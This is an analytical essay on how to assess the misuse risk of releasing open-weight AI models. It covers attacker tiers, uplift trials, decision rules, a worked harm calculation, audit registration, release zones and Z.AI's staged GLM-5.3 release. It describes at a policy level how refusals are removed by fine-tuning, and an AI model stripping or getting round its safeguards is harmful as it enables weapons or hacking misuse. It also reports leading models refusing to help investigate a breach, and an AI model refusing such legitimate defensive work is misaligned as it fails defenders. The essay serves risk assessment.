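Even if nobody shared a modified model, an attacker could use AI to make up for missing skills. Someone an assessor rated as a novice might then plan like a graduate or write training code like an engineer.

This creates a risk of counting the same help twice. If an assessor puts the novice in a higher tier because the new model will teach them biology, and then measures how much the model helps someone in that tier, the measured uplift will be too low. It is cleaner to rate attackers by what they can do with the AI tools they already have, without the model under assessment. Help from existing tools then raises the attacker's tier, and help from the new model counts as uplift. Assessors will need to revise the ratings as existing tools improve.

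The evidence differs for written knowledge, laboratory work and machine-learning skill.

AI help clearly improves novices' answers to written questions. The best example is the March 2026 biosecurity trial, in which novices using several leading models had a fourfold gain in accuracy. The ratio doesn't show what level they reached, since a rise from 5% to 20% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold. A written test also can't show whether someone could do the work. On Zhang's scale of domain knowledge, such a result could support moving a novice to "educated" but not to "skilled", which requires practical ability.

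Hong and colleagues (2026) tested practical work in a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices. Those who had help from mid-2025 AI models did not do significantly better on the main outcome than those without AI help. Laboratory results are much more relevant to biological weapons than quiz scores are, and these suggest that a good explanation doesn't replace practice.

But a trial of this size can miss a real effect. If half of the 153 novices had AI help, and the true success rate was 10% without it and 20% with it, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that the models didn't help them at all. Models have improved since, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models.

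*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested machine-learning skill by giving agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

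Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, but the pattern matters for fine-tuning because much of that work is engineering. Someone who wants to remove refusals or run a standard training job needs working code rather than an original idea, and an agent can write that code. GovAI's case study, in which a non-biologist fine-tuned a biological model with a coding agent, supports this. An attacker who wants to defeat a new safeguard, or teach a model a skill that has no published training method, needs research judgement, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked.

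AI help therefore weakens the boundary between people who can only run a model and people who can follow a fine-tuning recipe. It has not yet been shown to weaken the boundary between recipe-followers and people who can design their own training. This is another reason to split Zhang's S4 tier, which includes both these groups.

Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 real cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a plot or attack, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that attackers use AI, but not that it enabled them to do anything they couldn't have done otherwise. Hadley writes that a handful of people with a laptop can now assemble capabilities that recently required an intelligence service, but he offers no measurement of this. He is replying partly to Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, who argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without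 transforming what they can do. For attacks that depend on laboratory work, the trial by Hong and colleagues fits their view better than his.

### What still separates attackers after release

For small and medium-sized models, the ability to remove refusals no longer separates the tiers, because a hobbyist, a criminal group and a state programme can all start from a copy that answers nearly everything. Assessors should assume they do. Basic fine-tuning skill separates attackers less than it did, and falling compute prices will let more people use it. Money for training matters only to an attacker who wants something nobody has published.

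In biology and chemistry, the remaining differences are large. Downloading a model doesn't give an attacker practical experience, a laboratory, restricted materials or the money to pay for them, and there is little evidence so far that AI help replaces them. The virologist working alone and the programmer with a modified model therefore remain very different attackers, even if they run the same model. Private data also matters, because a state programme can train a model on its own unpublished results and never share the weights.

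The tiers merge further in hacking. A computer can often check the results, so the user needs less judgement, and an application can package the model with the tools it needs. Attackers still differ in whether they know of software flaws that nobody else has found, whether they have servers that investigators can't easily trace to them, and how many attempts they can make before a defender notices. These differences give a state or an experienced criminal group a real advantage, but a hobbyist faces fewer obstacles in hacking than in laboratory work.

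Attackers also differ in how soon they get a capability. A team that adds a dangerous skill to a model may keep it to itself for years, but if the team publishes the weights, ordinary users have the skill within a day. For refusal removal, ordinary users can have the modified model less than a week after the original release. Nobody has measured the delay for added skills. An assessor who assigns a capability to the professional tier should therefore say how long it is likely to stay there and whether the people in that tier have any reason to share it.

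## Which tier should decide whether the weights are released?

A developer can't publish a model's weights for hobbyists and withhold them from weapons programmes, so it has to make one decision even when test results differ between tiers. It could judge the release by the strongest plausible attacker, exclude states that could build such a model themselves, or use the tier where the release adds the most expected harm. These approaches can lead to different decisions, because the attacker who can do the most damage with a model may gain very little from it.

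### The strongest plausible attacker

Tse and colleagues judge an open-weight model's capability by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it by fine-tuning. An assessor of a closed model can instead test the system as the developer will run it, with refusals and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues would also set the danger threshold lower for an open-weight model, because the developer has no later controls to make up for a mistake. Anthropic's policy of April 2026, as Zhang quotes it, uses similar language, mentioning the "strongest and most plausible threat actors" in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

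The main argument for this rule is that a release is irreversible, while a developer that waits when the evidence is unclear can still release the weights later. Weaker attackers may also become able to do what strong ones can do today, as training gets cheaper and people share modified copies.

The irreversibility of a release is a reason for caution about every tier, and isn't by itself a reason to base the decision on the strongest. A developer could also be cautious by giving its simulated hobbyists ten times the computing power that hobbyists can afford today.

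The rule is very hard to satisfy when the strongest attacker is a state. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. But in its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic judges that it doesn't cross CBRN-4, the company's next threshold for such weapons. In a trial with experts, the model was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and made critical errors that led to unworkable protocols. Anthropic still calls its conclusion less clear than it would like, and warns that a clear answer may soon be difficult or impossible to get.

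Claude Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so Anthropic could release it with safeguards and tighten them later. The developer of an open-weight model with the same test results couldn't do this, so if it had to rule out any help to the strongest attacker, it would have to withhold the weights, and probably those of its more capable successors. More testing might not change this. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

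Withholding a model's weights also keeps them from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate a recent breach after leading American models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer that considers only the strongest attacker ignores benefits like this.

### Leaving out states that could build such a model

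Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, which excludes the strongest states. The argument for excluding them is that the marginal risk is low, because a state that can build an equally good model gains little from downloading one. Its weapons programme would be about as dangerous without the release. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was high-level consensus by January 2025 that assessors should judge openness by marginal risk, in comparison with closed models and other technologies.

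Because a developer can't undo a release and can do little afterward, Wallace and colleagues put more emphasis than in earlier OpenAI releases on what gpt-oss would add to existing technology. They concluded that it might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The argument works only for states that could build the model. Many can't, and these may include some of the moderately resourced programmes that Anthropic had in mind. A weapons programme with forty biologists and no team to train a model could gain a lot from published weights. An assessor should therefore exclude attackers because of what they can already build or obtain, not simply because they work for a state.

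Even a state with a large AI industry may benefit from published weights, because its weapons programme can download them without telling anyone. Otherwise, the programme might have to ask a domestic company for a model and explain why.

Comparing each release with what is already available can also hide a steady rise in risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound over successive releases. Suppose each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth of its previous value. No single release would look alarming, but after the tenth the chance would be about 2.6 times its starting value. A developer could guard against this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the models available two years earlier.

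### The tier with the most added harm

A developer could instead estimate how much harm the release adds in each tier and concentrate on the tier with the highest figure. Google DeepMind comes close to this when it says actors with low to medium resources are likely to gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. But the people who gain most individually don't necessarily add the most harm, because the total also depends on how many of them attempt an attack.

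The answer can also differ between kinds of harm, since OpenAI's main concern is novices in biology but advanced attackers in hacking.

For one kind of harm, the basic calculation is:

added successes = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

The numbers in this table are invented and only show how the calculation works.

| Tier | Attempts | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Added successes |
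|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| Organised groups | 20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| States | 2 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Organised groups account for 0.6 of the 0.72 added successes, so the release decision should depend on that tier. States are by far the most likely to succeed, but they would nearly always have succeeded without the model. Hobbyists make fifty times as many attempts as organised groups but add fewer successes, because hardly any of their attempts succeed.

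A small change can overturn this result. If the model raised the hobbyists' chance to 0.001 instead of 0.0002, they would add 0.9 successes (1,000 × 0.0009) and become the deciding tier. The hobbyists would overtake the organised groups at any chance above 0.0007.

Differences this small are almost impossible to measure directly. Suppose that 153 novices, the number in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, all used the model. If each had a 0.001 chance of success, the probability that none succeeded would be 86%. If each had a 0.0002 chance, it would be 97%. A trial with no successes would therefore barely help the assessor choose between hobbyists and organised groups. Assessors can test the steps of an attack separately, where success is more common, but they then have to make assumptions about how the steps depend on one another.

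The release may also change the number of attempts. If it persuaded another 1,000 hobbyists to try, each with the original 0.0002 chance of success, the expected number of successes in this tier would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, an increase of 0.3 instead of 0.1.

In hacking, a release can also reduce harm by helping defenders. Axios reports Z.AI's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Attackers in every tier lose an opportunity when someone fixes one of these flaws, so the added harm could be negative for some tiers. But defenders still have to fix the flaws, and attackers can use the same models to find them.

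### When some successes do more harm

Counting successes gives an attack by a hobbyist the same weight as an attack by a state. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that a successful attack does 1 unit of harm if it is by a hobbyist, 10 if it is by an organised group and 500 if it is by a state. In the original example, the release then adds 0.1 units of harm through hobbyists, 6 through organised groups and 10 through states. States become the deciding tier, although the model barely helps them. With the chances in the table, this happens whenever a state's success does more than 30 times as much harm as an organised group's.

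A state's success perhaps shouldn't count for so much, because a government may build a weapon and never use it, while a terrorist group that builds one probably intends to use it. The assessor would need to estimate the chance of use as well as the damage.

The developer should weigh the harm the release adds across all tiers, 16.1 units in this example, against the benefits. The deciding tier mainly shows where better evidence or stronger safeguards would make the most difference.

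Nobody seems to have measured, for a particular open-weight release, how many people in each tier would attempt an attack, how likely they would be to succeed with and without the model, and how much harm each successful attack would do. Trials with volunteers and records of past attacks give only indirect evidence. Anthropic admits that it has a limited understanding of the attackers and of how a model's capabilities translate into real-world risk, partly because access to information is restricted.

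An assessor can still try a range of values. If organised groups add the most harm under every reasonable assumption, the developer knows that the test for that tier matters most. If the tier that adds the most harm switches between hobbyists and states depending on the values used, the decision depends on a guess, and the developer can say which guess it is.

Testing several tiers is expensive. Casper and colleagues note that the computing costs of fine-tuning already make it hard to run tampering tests on many models. A developer can save money by first testing against the strongest attacker it considers plausible and running full tests for weaker ones only if that attacker succeeds.

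### Fixing the attacker before testing

Under any of these rules, a developer could be tempted to choose the attacker after seeing the results. Suppose that testers can make a model dangerous with a $1 million training budget but not with $10,000. The developer could report only the cheaper test and describe hobbyists as its main concern. Zhang proposes a way to prevent this, based on medicine and economics, where researchers register their plans before a trial:

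1. In its safety policy, the developer describes the attackers it is worried about, using all six attributes.
2. The developer fixes and registers the profile before testing and matches elicitation to it, from jailbreaks for an attacker who only writes prompts to fine-tuning for one who can change the weights.
3. In the model card, which describes a model's abilities and limitations, the developer explains how each test took account of the six attributes.
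4. An independent body audits the policy and the tests, and files the profiles and results in a public registry without the dangerous details.

The audit has two stages, modelled on ISO 9001, the international quality management standard. The auditor first checks that the safety policy covers all six attributes, and repeats this check if the developer changes its descriptions of attackers. Then, for each new frontier model, the auditor checks that the tests match the documented profiles. Readers of the registry could see which tiers developers had tested and where the gaps were.

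Testers would also have to justify the conditions participants work under. If they provide certain software or laboratory equipment, for example, Zhang wants them to explain which infrastructure tier it represents. Participants should also have time to get used to the equipment, because an attacker with six months would have time to learn it.

Registration would reveal whether a developer had changed the attacker, but it wouldn't stop the developer from choosing a weak one to begin with. A developer could register only a hobbyist with $500, test the model against that attacker and pass a consistency check. The auditor would also need to ask why the developer had left out stronger attackers, and the answer depends on the decision rule. The proposal doesn't settle this, because Zhang leaves staged release and acceptable levels of risk to future work.

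For open-weight models, the audit would also have to finish before the release. The auditor's second stage includes the model card, which developers usually publish along with the model. If the auditor found a serious mistake at that point, people would already have the weights.

Too much detail in the registered plan could weaken the tests. Zhang suggests registering the elicitation strategy, but a real attacker who finds a better training method will switch to it. A developer could instead register the attacker's skills, budget and time, and let testers change their methods within those limits if they report what they changed.

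### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues connect the risk assessment to a release decision by sorting models into three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, including for modified copies | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take protective measures | Restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers first |
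| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line for a particular kind of harm | Suspend or postpone the release until a new assessment |

The green zone is a demanding standard because it covers maliciously fine-tuned copies as well as the original model. To apply it, an assessor must decide who does the fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no rule for weighting their four types of actor.

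Two assessors could follow this advice and put the same model in different zones. In the invented example, one might look at the states' 61% chance of success and choose red. The other might notice that the model raised that chance by only one percentage point, and choose green or yellow.

Both sides could cite Tse and colleagues. They want assessors to consider what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, but they judge the added risk minimal if a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They recommend the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best closed ones and simplified evaluation for models well below them. The zones would be easier to interpret if developers had to state which tier decided the classification and whether another tier would have changed it.

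*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing the degree of openness on demonstrated safety and the risks in context, with restrictions where there are credible threats of misuse. Applying this proposal requires a similar judgement about which attackers are credible.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI tried a staged release with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. The company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, outscoring Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.AI said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

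Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI then widened access and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is partly the company's own account. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also reports that Z.AI released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with vetted partners.

During those two weeks, Z.AI could choose who used the model. After publication, hobbyists, criminal groups and states could all download it, and Z.AI acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used it.

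A delay gives defenders a head start if they use it to find and fix flaws. Two weeks may be enough to correct some widely used software, but many hospitals and factories will take longer to install the updates. Two weeks is also too short to simulate a team that trains the model for several months. DeepLearning.AI's article contrasts Z.AI's temporary restriction with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

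By staging the release, Z.AI postponed choosing which tier should decide it. Before publishing the weights, the company still had to judge whether the risk was acceptable once attackers in every tier had them. Tse and colleagues describe who received access and in what order, but they don't specify which attackers the security partners simulated or which zone the model was in when Z.AI published it.
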